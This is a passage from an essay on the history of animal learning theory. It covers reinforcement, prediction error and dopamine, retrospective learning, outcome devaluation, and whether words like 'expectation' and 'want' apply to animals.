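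The reason is that the usual 20 minutes of drawing now earn only 4 minutes of sums. To get the usual 10 minutes of sums, the child would have to draw for 50. The condition predicts that drawing will rise above 20 minutes, but not how far. Other terms should have other effects:

| Terms | Ratio | Sums that follow 20 minutes of drawing | Predicted effect on drawing |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10 minutes of drawing, 2 of sums | 5 | 4 minutes | Increase |
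| 10 minutes of drawing, 5 of sums | 2 | 10 minutes | None |
| 10 minutes of drawing, 10 of sums | 1 | 20 minutes | Decrease, if the child must do the sums |

The last row shows why Premack's rule had worked so well. He usually exchanged the two activities one for one, so the required ratio was 1. A ratio of 1 exceeds the free ratio exactly when the animal, given free access to both activities, does more of the reinforcing one. His rule is therefore a special case of the later condition.

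The terms in the first row also make drawing a poor reward for sums, even though the child is fond of drawing. If 2 minutes of sums earn 10 minutes of drawing, the child's usual 10 minutes of sums earn 50 minutes of drawing, far more than the usual 20.

Experimenters have found both results. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a 1980 study of schoolchildren who coloured far more than they did arithmetic. When the terms restricted arithmetic, the children coloured more to get it. Colouring could also fail to reinforce arithmetic. In 1979 Timberlake and a colleague made eating reinforce running in rats, then made running reinforce eating, by changing the terms within the session. They did not change how long the rats had gone without food. So the time since a rat last ate, which a behaviourist might cite instead of saying it wants food, doesn't determine whether food will reinforce its behaviour.

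### What the minutes measure

The child's 20 minutes and 10 minutes are clock readings, but they could also be a record of what the child prefers. Texas Wesleyan University restates Premack's probabilities as "relative preferences". *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, a 2025 paper, borrows the economists' term "revealed preference" for the way pigeons divide their time. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan treat the free-choice record as an estimate of motivation, and say that reinforcement occurs when a schedule restricts how the animal can express that motivation. Premack had hoped to use the probabilities to find out whether the concept of motivation was needed, but his successors treated them as signs of an underlying motivation.

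The predictions don't depend on this addition. Someone who rejects talk of a child's preferences can still divide 10 by 2 and get the same answer. If "prefers drawing" means only "spends more time drawing when free to do either", it adds nothing mental. In ordinary use, though, a preference is supposed to explain how people spend their time, and people can spend less time on the activity they prefer. Someone with diabetes may spend a minute a day injecting insulin and three hours watching television, but would give up television first.

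Premack's rule handles this case badly because it ranks activities by duration. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan object that nothing guarantees time is the right scale. Their own condition handles it better, because it compares each activity only with its usual amount. It correctly implies that the person will do more of whatever is needed to keep up the injections. But we can't tell from the minutes spent on each activity that the person would do almost anything for the insulin and rather little for the television. Saying that they want the insulin more does convey this. A behaviourist can get the same information from a later version of the theory, but only by also measuring how strongly an animal resists a change in each activity.

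Free choice also depends on an animal's history. In an experiment by Terry Belke, described in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, pigeons could get food at red or green about every 40 seconds. During training, red was always paired with a colour that provided food twice as often, and green with one that provided it half as often. When Belke let the birds choose between red and green, they spent four times as long at green, although both had given food at the same rate. An experimenter who took this preference as a simple measure of how good each colour had been would be badly wrong. The preference can be recorded without mentioning a mind, but the result holds only for an animal with that history in those conditions, so experimenters need to know the history or repeat the measurement.

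### Food and the state of the animal

Peter Killeen, a psychologist at Arizona State University, concluded from Premack's work that reinforcement is what happens when one action lets an animal go on to another that is biologically more potent (*Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, 2014). His 2017 paper with Kenneth Jacobs, "Coal is not black, snow is not white, food is not a reinforcer", argues that whether food reinforces depends on what it allows the animal to do and what the animal is currently disposed to do, just as whether snow looks white depends on the light and the eye as well as the snow. Killeen and Jacobs wanted the state of the organism to be an explicit term in the scheme of situation, response and consequence.

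The rats' reinforcers changed while their food deprivation stayed the same, so establishing operations, such as a period without food, are not enough by themselves to explain reinforcement. Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who continue Skinner's programme, can cite these operations instead of inferring an inner state, because an experimenter can control them directly.

In *Disequilibrium in behavior analysis*, Jacobs, Morford and King (2019) present the approach that grew out of response deprivation as a general theory of reinforcement. They distinguish the conditions it specifies from establishing operations and related concepts. The theory takes the animal's state into account through its free behaviour, which an experimenter can observe.

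The organism's state need not be mental in the sense at issue here, even if Killeen and Jacobs are right that the definition must include the state itself. Low blood sugar is a state of the organism that isn't about anything, and a creature can be disposed to eat without any thought of food. Including the organism in the definition means giving up on defining reinforcers by the stimulus alone, an approach Meehl had already thought hopeless.

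### Food as a guide to more food

If food has no fixed power to strengthen behaviour, it may not strengthen behaviour at all. Timothy Shahan argued in 2017 that behaviour analysts relied on a hidden process of strengthening while officially denying that they had a theory of one. He called it a "potentially unfalsifiable assumption" (quoted in de Haan and Simon, 2024, *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*). He proposed instead that animals learn which events predict which others, and that food affects how they act on what they have learned, depending on their state at the time.

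Researchers in Auckland had reached a similar view by studying what pigeons do just after they eat. Davison and Baum (2007), in *Local Effects of Delayed Food*, gave five pigeons two keys that sometimes produced food, with delays of up to 8 seconds between the peck and the food. After food from one key, the birds briefly favoured that key, and they favoured it more strongly if the delay on the *other* key was longer. Davison and Baum thought this counted against the idea that food strengthens a peck by an amount that depends only on that food and its own delay. They concluded that food "guides, rather than strengthens, behavior" and wanted to avoid the word "reinforcement". The result is not decisive, because they measured preference as a ratio of pecks on the two keys, and a longer delay might have raised that ratio by weakening pecking on the other key.

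Sarah Cowie, Davison and Douglas Elliffe claimed in the title of a 2011 paper that food signals the time and location of future food. A later experiment distinguishes this claim from the simplest idea of strengthening, that food makes the peck before it more likely. Cowie, Zhai and Elliffe (2021), in *Surprise! Pigeons and humans respond similarly to unexpected reinforcers*, gave five pigeons a choice of two keys on each trial. Only one key produced wheat, always the one that had not produced it on the trial before. If the strengthening idea were right, the birds should have returned to the key that had just produced wheat. After 110 sessions of up to 41 trials each, all five tended to choose the other key.

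Food could instead have strengthened the whole pattern of left, right, left, right. To test this, Cowie and colleagues broke the pattern on about one trial in twenty. Suppose food comes from the left, the right, the left, and then the left again when the right was due. On the next trial, a bird that continues the old pattern will go left, while a bird that uses the last food as a signal will go right.

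All five birds went to the other key more often than not, as the signalling account predicts. For four of them, the *z* scores, which measure how far a result is from chance, ranged from 2.19 to 5.24. A score above about 2 is unlikely to be due to luck. The fifth bird scored 1.52. Four children, all aged four, played a similar game with treats under two teacups. Three of them also tended to switch after a surprise, though each child had only five surprises, too few to show much. The fourth, J, went back to the same cup every time, and once gleefully accused the experimenter of making a mistake.

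The pigeon result rules out a fixed pattern of alternation, but another explanation based on strengthening is still possible. The law of effect was always about what an animal does in similar circumstances, and having just eaten on the left is a different circumstance from having just eaten on the right. Over thousands of trials, food had followed a peck to the right whenever the bird had last eaten on the left, so it could have strengthened pecking to the right in that circumstance. De Haan and Simon, who would like to abandon strengthening, accept that results of this kind don't contradict it, because its defenders can treat switching as a response, with food as both a signal and a reinforcer.

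De Haan and Simon also describe experiments in which children walked between playmats to watch videos. In one condition, the colour of a mat showed how long its video would be, and the children walked faster towards longer videos. They also walked more slowly after a long video than after a short one, the opposite of what we would expect if the last video had strengthened walking. A defender of strengthening can again point to the colours, since walking to a yellow mat had led to long videos before. The slower walking after a long video is harder to explain, but it might be due to reluctance to leave or a contrast with the video that had just ended.

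Many behaviour analysts have kept the older idea. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, still call reinforcement the primary mechanism for explaining behaviour.

### Whether a signal needs someone to read it

In 1980, the behaviour analyst Jack Michael objected to calling one stimulus a signal for another, or saying that it predicts the other. In a passage that ABA Technologies' *A Signal Experience* quotes, he says these descriptions go beyond correlation because they bring in the organism "as a processor of information". Cowie and colleagues give some grounds for his concern when they write that experience allows "the development of expectation" and that behaviour depends on the likely future, as extrapolated from the past.

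"Information" has a mathematical sense that doesn't refer to minds. In the alternating task, someone who knows nothing about the last trial has an even chance of guessing where the next food will be, while someone who knows where the last food was can be certain. The location of the last food therefore carries one bit of information about the location of the next, which is the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. This would still be true if the dispensers ran by themselves in an empty chamber.

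But the correlation alone doesn't explain why the pigeon pecks on the right. Something in the bird must also differ according to where it last ate, and that difference must affect where it pecks. The difference could be a habit in Hull's sense, or an expectancy in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, which would include the food that pecking on the right will bring. Skinner's followers have always called the light in a rat's chamber a discriminative stimulus, meaning that the rat presses more when it is on, and they don't think this commits them to expectancies. If food on the left is a signal only in that sense, Michael has no reason to worry. But the signal does bring back expectancy if the bird's state has to be identified by the food still to come.

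De Haan and Simon want to avoid the choice. They favour a theory by Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert that treats learning as a form of natural selection and needs neither "strength" nor "expectation". Its central law is roughly

change in behaviour ∝ covariance of the behaviour with an event × effect of that event on fitness.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and fitness here means the organism's survival. A pigeon pecks more if pecking goes with getting food and food goes with staying alive. So a reinforcer is any event that statistically predicts fitness in a given context. Unlike Skinner's definition, this one offers an explanation of why food reinforces behaviour and knots in the wood don't.

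The law has trouble with Thorndike's drinker, for whom alcohol works as a reward although it shortens life. A defender could reply that the law concerns what predicted survival for the drinker's ancestors, but then an experimenter would have to reconstruct a distant past to find out whether an untried event will reinforce behaviour. Premack's method is much more useful for this, because it needs only a clock and a session in which the animal can choose freely among activities. The law also describes how behaviour changes over time without explaining how a pigeon keeps track of the covariance, so it leaves open whether the bird does this by forming expectancies.

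The experiments on alternating keys also can't show whether a bird is acting from habit or expectation. A bird with the habit "after food on the left, peck right" and a bird that expects food on the right will peck the same key as long as the food there stays the same and the bird still eats it. The two birds should behave differently if the food loses its value before they can peck for it again.

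## 1968 onward: Surprise, prediction error and expectation as a number

Experiments on classical conditioning in the late 1960s showed that an animal does not connect two events just because they happen together. An older, simpler view of learning had held that it does, and people who held that view did not have to say that one event predicts the other, wording that Jack Michael disliked. The experiments led to a formula in which "expectation" is the name of a sum.

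### Shocks with and without a tone

Robert Rescorla, a psychologist at Yale, distinguished pairing from contingency. A tone and a shock are paired whenever they occur together. *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (Rescorla, 1968) uses "contingency" to mean how the probability of a shock during the tone compares with its probability at other times. If shocks are equally likely at all times, the tone and shock can be paired often without any contingency between them.

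Rescorla trained 24 rats to press a lever for food, then removed the levers for five two-hour sessions. In each session a two-minute tone sounded twelve times. One group of rats received twelve shocks per session at random moments, whether or not the tone was on. The tone filled a fifth of the session, so on average 2.4 of these shocks fell during it. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside the tone. The remaining rats also received an average of 2.4 shocks per session, but at random moments.

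The rats then got their levers back, and Rescorla played the tone while they pressed for food, because frightened rats press less. The tone sharply reduced pressing only in the rats that had received all their shocks during it. The rats given twelve random shocks had received just as many shocks during the tone, but they carried on pressing.

A second experiment, with 80 rats, varied the probability of shock both with and without the tone. The tone had little or no effect whenever the two probabilities were equal. Rats with a 10% chance of shock during each tone, and none at other times, were considerably more afraid of the tone than rats with a 40% chance in every two-minute period, even though the 40% group had received far more shocks during the tone.

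Rescorla suggested that shocks during the tone build up fear of it, while shocks at other times build up an opposing inhibition. He had to call it "perhaps fortuitous" that the two cancel when shock is equally likely with and without the tone. He disliked the alternative explanation that the rats estimate both probabilities and compare them. In a passage quoted in *Classical Conditioning*, he doubts that animals count events over long periods and "somehow arrive at probability estimates", and thinks they might use simple "tricks" that give the same result.

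### The light that rats did not learn about

Leon Kamin, at McMaster University, found another case in which pairing failed. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food, and four times a day a three-minute signal ended in a brief shock. The signal was a noise, a light or both together. Kamin then turned on the light alone and divided the number of presses during the light by the total number during the light and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the light made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

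| Training | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---:|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together with a stronger shock, 8 trials | 0.14 |

The rats in the first two rows had the same eight pairings of light and shock. But those that had already learned about the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never had the light paired with shock. Kamin called this blocking.

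The rats noticed the light, at least on the first trial with both signals, although he had first supposed that the noise took up their attention and kept them from noticing it. After 16 trials with the noise, the typical ratio among 153 rats was 0.02. When the light was first added, the ratio rose to 0.15 before the shock came, so the rats were reacting to the light.

The last row of the table suggested a different explanation, because blocking largely disappeared when the shock was made stronger at the same time as the light was added. Rats that received the strong shock from the beginning still showed blocking, so strength alone was not responsible. Kamin proposed that an animal forms a new association only if the shock prompts some "mental work", which happens only if the shock "surprises" the animal. Once the noise has reliably come before a shock of a certain strength, another such shock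 after the noise does not surprise the animal.

Part of this reasoning was circular, as Kamin acknowledged. The rats learned a little on the first trial with both signals, and he used this as part of his evidence that the shock on that trial was slightly surprising. Postman had made a similar complaint about satisfaction. To avoid the circularity, someone had to say how surprising a shock would be before seeing what the animal learned from it.

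### Surprise as a subtraction

Rescorla and Allan Wagner did this in 1972, with a rule for how much a cue's strength changes on each trial:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − summed strength of all cues present)

A cue's strength is how strongly the animal connects it with the outcome. The outcome is a number that depends on the size of the shock and is zero if there is no shock. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which replaces Kamin's surprise.

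Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the shock counts as 1. On the first trial with noise alone, the noise gains 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 in strength. On the second it gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and after 16 trials its strength is within 0.0001 of 1. When the experimenter then adds the light, the error is practically zero, so the light stays at 0. Without the earlier training, both cues start at 0 and the error is 1. Each gains 0.5 on the first trial, their sum reaches 1, and learning stops. If a stronger shock counts as 2, the error on the first trial with both cues is 1 even after training with the noise, and the light gains 0.5.

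Kamin found with a more sensitive test that the "blocked" rats had learned slightly about the light, and that all of that learning came from the first trial with both signals. The rule can also fit this result. If the noise had reached only 0.9 before that trial, the error would be 0.1 and each cue would gain 0.05. The sum would then be 1, so later trials would add nothing.

Applying the rule to Rescorla's experiment means treating the chamber as a cue that is always present and each two-minute period as a trial. For rats with a 40% chance of shock at all times, shocks without the tone bring the chamber's strength to around 0.4. The average outcome during the tone is also 0.4, so the tone ends up near 0. If shocks come only during the tone, in 10% of tone periods, the chamber ends up near 0 and the tone near 0.1. As long as the learning rate is the same with and without a shock, the tone's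 strength settles around the difference between the probabilities of shock with and without the tone. The balance that had looked accidental therefore follows from the arithmetic, and the rat only has to adjust the strengths of the cues present, without comparing probabilities.

The rule also predicts that a cue can lose strength even when the usual shock follows it. Suppose an experimenter trains a noise and a light separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together before the usual shock. Their sum is 2, so the error is −1, and each cue falls to 0.5. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla in which presenting two trained cues together, followed by the usual reinforcer, weakened the response to each. So the same event can strengthen or weaken a cue, depending on what the animal has already learned about the other cues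 present.

Blocking doesn't prove this rule right. In Rescorla and Wagner's theory, the shock becomes ineffective because other cues already account for it. Pearce and Hall (1980) discuss another family of theories, in which the cue becomes ineffective instead. In their own version, animals learn less about a cue once its consequences are no longer uncertain.

### What the word "expectation" adds to the rule

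Rescorla and Wagner stated their rule in terms of associative strength. They also offered a more cognitive wording of the central idea, that organisms learn only when events violate their expectations, but the calculations don't use it. De Haan and Simon describe the original model as neutral about the cognitive mechanisms behind blocking.

Later writers have used "expectation" in different senses. Navarro's *RW1972*, an explanation of the model's mathematics, defines "the expectation" of the outcome as the summed strength of the cues present. The caption to Macmillan's *Expectation in Classical Conditioning* describes a cue that sets up an expectation, which "in turn leads to" behaviour, so the expectation there is a state in the animal that causes behaviour.

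In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, Navarro's sum might be only an intervening variable, a summary of how past trials affect present behaviour. For the textbook's version to be true, the sum must be a hypothetical construct, meaning that something in the animal varies as the sum does. Psychologists could not settle this by watching rats press levers, but neuroscientists later found a promising candidate for the error, though not for the sum.

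### An estimate for each moment

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not represent time within a trial. It gives a negative error on a trial without a shock, but a missing shock is not a stimulus, so it can affect a rat only at a time when a shock was due. In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which calculates an error at every moment.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, begin with the quantity that the learner has to estimate:

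V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the mathematical expectation, so V(t) is a fact about the animal's surroundings. V̂(t) is the animal's stored estimate of V(t), which may be wrong.

To check an estimate directly, the animal would have to wait for all the later rewards and remember which estimates to correct. The method avoids this by comparing each estimate with the next one. The temporal-difference error is

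δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

If the estimate falls from 1 to 0 and no reward arrives in between, δ is −1 (taking γ as 1), and the earlier estimate was probably too high. The procedure adds δ(t), multiplied by a learning rate, to V̂(t).

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before some juice, the juice counts as 1, and γ is 1. The estimate for the moment just before the juice rises first. On later trials this higher estimate produces a positive error one moment earlier, and so on back to the light. It goes no further, because nothing reliably precedes the light. The errors are then:

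| Event | Reward | Next estimate | Current estimate | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice arrives when due | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice when due | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had recorded single neurons in the brains of monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical important for learning from rewards. At first, most of these neurons fired a short burst when the monkey got a drop of juice. The monkey then learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get juice. After several days of training, the neurons fired a burst at the light and kept to their usual rate when the juice came. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its usual rate just when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus to mark the moment.

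The recordings match the pattern in the table, which Schultz and his colleagues took as evidence that the neurons' output is a prediction error. The match is imperfect, because dopamine neurons also respond to new stimuli the first few times they appear, even though no reward has followed them. To get the timing of the drop right, the model needs a separate signal for each moment after the light. The researchers admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus this way.

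After describing when the neurons fire, Schultz and colleagues remark that their language "already incorporates the idea" that dopamine activity encodes expectations. Calling the juice "expected" is already an interpretation of the recordings. One can instead say that firing drops if a light comes on and juice does not follow at the usual delay.

### Looking backwards from the reward

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2022 in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They give the example of a child learning that a bell means an ice cream van. Hardly any sounds in the street lead to ice cream, so it is simpler for the child to wait until ice cream arrives and then think back to what came before it than to keep track of what follows every sound. In their theory, animals learn backward in this way, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth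 learning.

Forward and backward probabilities can differ a great deal. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and ten rewards arrive, each just after a tone. The probability of a reward given a tone is 10%, while the probability that a tone came before a given reward is 100%. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain how an animal could get the forward probability from the backward one:

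P(reward follows tone) = P(tone preceded reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(tone)

In the example this is 1 × 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. So the theory still includes a prediction, which the animal works out from a stored backward association when it needs to act.

An experiment by Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), reported in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, favoured the prediction-error account. They gave mice rewards beyond those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When the extra rewards had a cue of their own, neither changed. Both kinds of extra reward make rewards more common in the absence of the original cue, so on Rescorla's measure of contingency both should have weakened the responses to that cue. Both also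 lower the share of rewards that the original cue precedes, so on the backward theory, too, both should have weakened the responses.

*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, concluded that these findings reaffirm the temporal-difference account. The word "believes" in its title is partly technical. In this field, a "belief state" is a set of probabilities for the different situations the animal might be in, and the prediction error depends on those probabilities.

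Evidence for the backward theory followed in early 2026. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a short tone came before sugar water. Mice whose trials were a minute apart needed 94 trials on average to learn this. Mice that waited ten minutes between trials needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. They found the same tenfold difference between gaps of 30 and 300 seconds. In the standard temporal-difference method, the modeller chooses the learning rate. The modeller could set it ten times as high for the longer gap, but that choice wouldn't follow from the method. In the backward theory, learning from each reward grows in proportion to the time since the last one.

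Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories on forgetting. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue usually relearn it quickly, so the original learning must survive in some form. Prediction-error theorists explain this by supposing that the animal infers it has entered a new situation and stores a separate estimate for it. According to the backward theory, unrewarded cues don't change the old association, because an animal updates its estimate of what precedes rewards only when it gets a reward.

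In the experiment, mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard only the first tone, without reward, for five daily sessions, and on later days heard only the second tone, which still led to sugar water. If the mice had stored the first tone's association safely during those five days, rewards after a different tone should not have affected it. But when the first tone led to sugar water again, these mice were slower to relearn it than the second tone. In another group that heard both tones in the same sessions, 40% of the mice never responded to the first tone again. Preventing the dopamine response to the second tone's rewards preserved the memory of the first.

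Jeong and colleagues also reply to the 2025 experiment that mice may treat two cues as alike if both lead to the same reward, which would protect the original cue when the extra rewards have a cue too. This is plausible, and they point to signs of it in the other team's data, but they concede that neither theory naturally explains such generalisation. In October 2026 *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on applying these ideas to autism, still listed the backward theory as an alternative to prediction error.

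The dispute matters more to neuroscience than to the status of "expectation", because under either theory the animal has running estimates that experience corrects. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the equations of the backward theory, which contain stored numbers that move towards each new observation by a fraction of the difference.

### Whether the number is about anything

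Skinner had complained that psychologists who explain behaviour by an expectancy still have to explain the expectancy. These rules largely explain it. The present estimate follows from past outcomes and a learning rate, and updating it takes only storage, subtraction and multiplication. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes work by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard, who traced the calculation of the error in mice to a circuit of just two types of neuron. The calculation does not require any neuron to understand what juice is. This meets Dennett's requirement that a theory eventually explain the intelligence it assumes, at least for this small piece of intelligence.

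The error can account for some behaviour that looks like disappointment. Animals that don't find their usual food may search for it or become aggressive. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* suggests that they may have inherited a tendency to do this whenever the error is negative. If so, Tinklepaugh's monkey might have searched under the cup because lettuce was worth less than the number the monkey had stored for that cup.

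But this number represents only how much reward is expected. If Tinklepaugh had replaced the banana with another fruit the monkey liked equally well, the prediction error would have been zero, and the monkey should not have searched. An expectancy in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense includes the particular thing expected, so a monkey expecting a banana could still react to the swap. A single stored value therefore replaces only part of what Tolman meant by expectancy.

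The remaining question is whether the amount is about the juice or is only a physical quantity that past juice has affected. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that states like this do have content and that their content explains something. In 2014 Shea argued that a prediction-error signal is about another representation, the stored value. A burst indicates that the stored value was too low, and a drop indicates that it was too high.

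Suppose a monkey has stored 0.8 for a green light and 0.3 for a red one, and reaches for the green. On Monday the green light delivers more juice. On Tuesday the experimenter has swapped the amounts, and the monkey reaches for green again and gets less. An account of its neurons and muscles explains the reach equally well on both days. To explain why the reach succeeded on Monday and failed on Tuesday, we have to compare the stored numbers with how much juice each light actually delivers. Shea holds that content provides this kind of explanation.

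A sceptic can accept the comparison but deny that it involves content. A shoe's bad fit can explain a blister, but the shoe is not about the foot. Pointing out that the monkey's number adjusts to errors doesn't answer the sceptic, because a leather shoe also stretches with wear until it fits.

A better reply is that the monkey has to choose a light before either delivers juice, and it uses the stored number in place of the juice to make that choice. The shoe never stands in for an absent foot in this way. This seems a good reason to say that the number is about future juice, and it doesn't assume that the monkey, or anything inside it, is already intelligent.

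Even then, a "prediction error" need not mean that a prediction was false. If one unit of juice follows a light on half of all trials, an estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, but the error on every trial is still +0.5 or −0.5. Whether the estimate is true depends on the average across trials, which the animal never observes directly.

The content of the dopamine signal depends on which theory of it is correct. In the temporal-difference account, a burst at the light means that more reward is coming than the last estimate allowed for. In the backward theory, the same burst marks the light as an event whose cause is worth finding. If the backward theory is right, Shea's description of the signal would be wrong, though a stored estimate could still be about juice. Even if experiments only decide which equations fit, as a sceptic might say, the equations fit only if certain numbers vary with rewards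 and others with cues, and anyone who states that condition has already said a good deal about what the numbers are for.

This account does not require a subject who expects anything. The stored value is a state of one part of the monkey's brain, and it can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the monkey as a whole anticipates juice. A high value also does not show that the monkey wants juice now. The value stored for the light yesterday may be unchanged even if the monkey has just drunk its fill.

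## 1981 onward: When a reward-trained creature can be said to want something

An experimenter can test whether an animal wants the reward it works for by making the reward unattractive, then checking whether the animal still works for it before experiencing the outcome of that work again. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats at Cambridge to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free, whatever they did. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after it ate that food. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those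 with an aversion to the free food.

No food came during the test. If pressing had still produced pellets, the law of effect could have explained a drop in pressing, because a rat could have pressed, tasted a pellet it now disliked, and pressed less as a result. Both groups had earned food by pressing and had fallen ill after eating, and neither had learned anything new about the lever. They differed only in which food had come before the illness. If food simply strengthens the presses it follows, training had strengthened pressing equally in both groups, and they should have pressed equally in the test.

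The rat became ill after eating, not after pressing. Skinner could count the illness as part of the rat's history, but that history explains the drop in pressing only if we add that pressing used to produce the food that later made the rat ill, and that this connection still has an effect inside the rat. Explaining why Seward's rats turned towards the box where they had just eaten requires much the same addition.

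The rats might instead have disliked the place where they used to eat the sickening food. In the first experiment, the two foods came on separate days, which does not fully rule this out. In the second, the foods alternated strictly within each session, so the chamber was equally associated with both. Later tests, in which the rats relearned to press, also confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong as the other group's.

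### What would justify "believes" and "wants"

In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) looked for a rule for deciding when an animal's behaviour does not warrant mental words, and found none in Griffin or Dennett. Griffin was impressed by caddis fly larvae, which build cases from rectangles of leaf and cut new shapes to repair a trimmed case. But people easily see intentions, even in triangles and circles moving in a film.

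Heyes thought Dennett's two guidelines for using mental words could conflict. One was to use them for whatever selection has designed well, and the other was to avoid them where a mechanical explanation is available. For example, natural selection has favoured the way bees carry their dead out of the hive, but the bees may only be responding to oleic acid from the corpse.

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an animal's behaviour counts as intentional action only if it meets two criteria. The belief criterion requires that the behaviour depend on the animal's knowledge that the behaviour brings about a certain outcome, and the desire criterion requires that it depend on the animal's wanting that outcome. If a rat's lever pressing meets both, the rat presses because doing so is rational given what it believes and wants.

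Outcome devaluation tests the desire. An experimenter can test the belief by changing what the behaviour brings about. Wayne Hershberger, for example, made a food bowl move away from chicks faster than they could approach it, and towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept approaching, and got the food only about 30% of the time. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that a 30% success rate might be enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching brings food.

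Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with one pigeon's record. The bird had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld food on any trial in which it pecked. At first it pecked every time and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

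The pigeon went back to pecking each time it got food by not pecking. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Classical conditioning explains the result well, since a signal that comes before food attracts pecks regardless of what the pecks achieve.

Failing such a test doesn't prove that an animal has no beliefs or desires, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. In Heyes and Dickinson's example, rats work for sugar water when hungry. Thirst affects their behaviour only if they have already drunk sugar water while thirsty, though someone might expect it to change how much they want the sugar water even without that experience.

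*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes the same pattern with fullness. Hungry rats learned to press for pellets, and the experimenters then fed some of them until they were full. The full rats pressed less than hungry ones only if they had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before the test. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain pressing by hours without food instead of by wanting. Two equally full rats that have earned the same pellets by pressing can still press at different rates because only one has learned what the pellets are like when it is full.

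Allen and Bekoff also argued that a state can have content without producing rational behaviour, and suggested a predator's "search image" of its prey as a possible case. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could then tell such a state from one with no content. Because evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, behaviour that involves no beliefs will often look sensible there. They concluded that experimenters must test animals in situations where the sensible behaviour differs from the evolved one.

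### Whether an association would do

Heyes had also discussed the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's objection that we can't define beliefs and desires independently of the law that is supposed to connect them with action. We infer that the rat wants food from its lever pressing, then explain the pressing by saying that it wants food. Rosenberg thought the worst consequence was that such a law could never connect with other sciences. Outcome devaluation partly answers the objection. The experimenter changes the rat's liking for pellets by making the rat ill, and can check the change by offering it pellets with no lever present. Hilgard had defended Thorndike's "satisfaction" in the same way, by pointing to a separate observation.

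Even so, a belief may not be needed to explain the drop in pressing. Adams and Dickinson discussed their results in terms of whether the reinforcer is part of the association formed in training. If it is, the idea of pressing could call up the idea of the pellet, and the pellet's new link with illness could make the rat press less. The drop also follows from MacCorquodale and Meehl's laws. If the expectancy that pressing leads to a pellet has a strength of 0.9, and illness lowers the pellet's value from 1 to 0, the tendency to press falls from 0.9 to 0.

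An association of this kind only joins two ideas, whereas a belief that pressing *causes* food also represents how they are related. Rats press less if the same food starts to arrive just as often without pressing. This looks like sensitivity to causes, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule can also produce it if we treat the chamber as a cue that competes with pressing.

A reply that attributes less to the rat is that it associates the *lever* with the pellet, as the pigeon associated its signal with food, and so approaches the lever less once the pellet is unpleasant. Having rats push a single rod left or right for different foods makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

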